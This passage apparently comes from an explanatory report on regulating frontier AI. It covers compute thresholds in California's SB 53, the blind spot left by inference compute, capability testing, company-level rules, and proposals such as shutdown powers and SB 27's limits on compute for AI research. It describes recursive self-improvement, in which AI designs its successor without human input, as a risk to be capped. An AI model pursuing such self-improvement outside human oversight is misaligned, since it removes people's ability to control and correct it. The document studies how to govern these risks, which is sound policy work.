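Lowering a threshold every year would keep it close to a fixed level of danger. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a threshold that starts at 10^26 would have to fall to 10^23 after three years. By then it would cover many small companies, which California's legislature wanted to spare.

California's yearly review may instead push the threshold up, because officials have to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on the most advanced models, and those use more compute each year. But the compute needed to reach a given level of danger is falling, so no single threshold can track both. The legislature wrote into SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it may need to pass another law when they do.

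Counting inference would address the blind spot, but Ord sees a basic difficulty. Present thresholds apply to dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that included inference would apply to uses of an object. The same model could be under the limit for a customer who asked short questions and over it for one who let it think for a week. Ord suggests covering every model pre-trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and any model above a lower figure, such as 10^24, that has been trained to reason at length. He acknowledges that this is more complicated and less clear-cut. If most developers now give their models that training, it would also be close to a plain threshold of 10^24.

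Rules could instead rely on tests of a model's abilities, which work regardless of where those abilities came from. In Ord's reading, the EU could switch to such tests under its existing law, but California would have to change SB 53. Test results depend on how long the tester lets the model think, so a quick test could miss abilities that a determined user would find. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models already requires developers to take inference into account.

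Tests also have to wait until a model exists, whereas a developer can estimate its training compute before it starts. SB 53 directs officials to favour definitions that developers can check before training begins and that outsiders can verify, and compute meets both conditions better than ability does. It therefore makes sense to use compute to decide who has to test early, and the test results to decide what happens next. Someone would still have to test widely used models that fall below the compute threshold.

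Lawmakers could also regulate companies instead of models, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025. Ord thinks hidden progress inside laboratories strengthens the case for this approach. A rule that covers everything a company does would apply whether an ability came from pre-training, long thinking or better research. But it is hard to choose which companies to cover. SB 53 uses revenue, so a new company with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell would escape most of the law's duties, as would a small group with Byrnes's algorithm.

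California may soon go further. The proposals in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, include basic standards for all AI companies, independent testing from training through deployment, and emergency powers to shut down a model. The state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor without human input. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, also concludes that California will have to respond to the risk from recursive self-improvement. It warns that acting too early can lock in rules that don't work and that waiting can leave people unprotected.

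On 7 December 2026, a California senator introduced SB 27. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would set proportional limits on the computing power a company can use for AI research and development, and require a delay before the company can use a new model for that work. Mowshowitz supports the bill but expects very good objections to its main provisions.

In a software intelligence explosion, a limit on the computing power a company can use for AI research would restrict both the AI researchers and their experiments, even if every training run were small. Training thresholds largely don't cover this work. To enforce the limit, inspectors would have to tell research apart from ordinary use on the same chips, which is harder than adding up the operations in one training run. The limit would also slow research less each time better methods let a company run more AI researchers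 on the same computing power.
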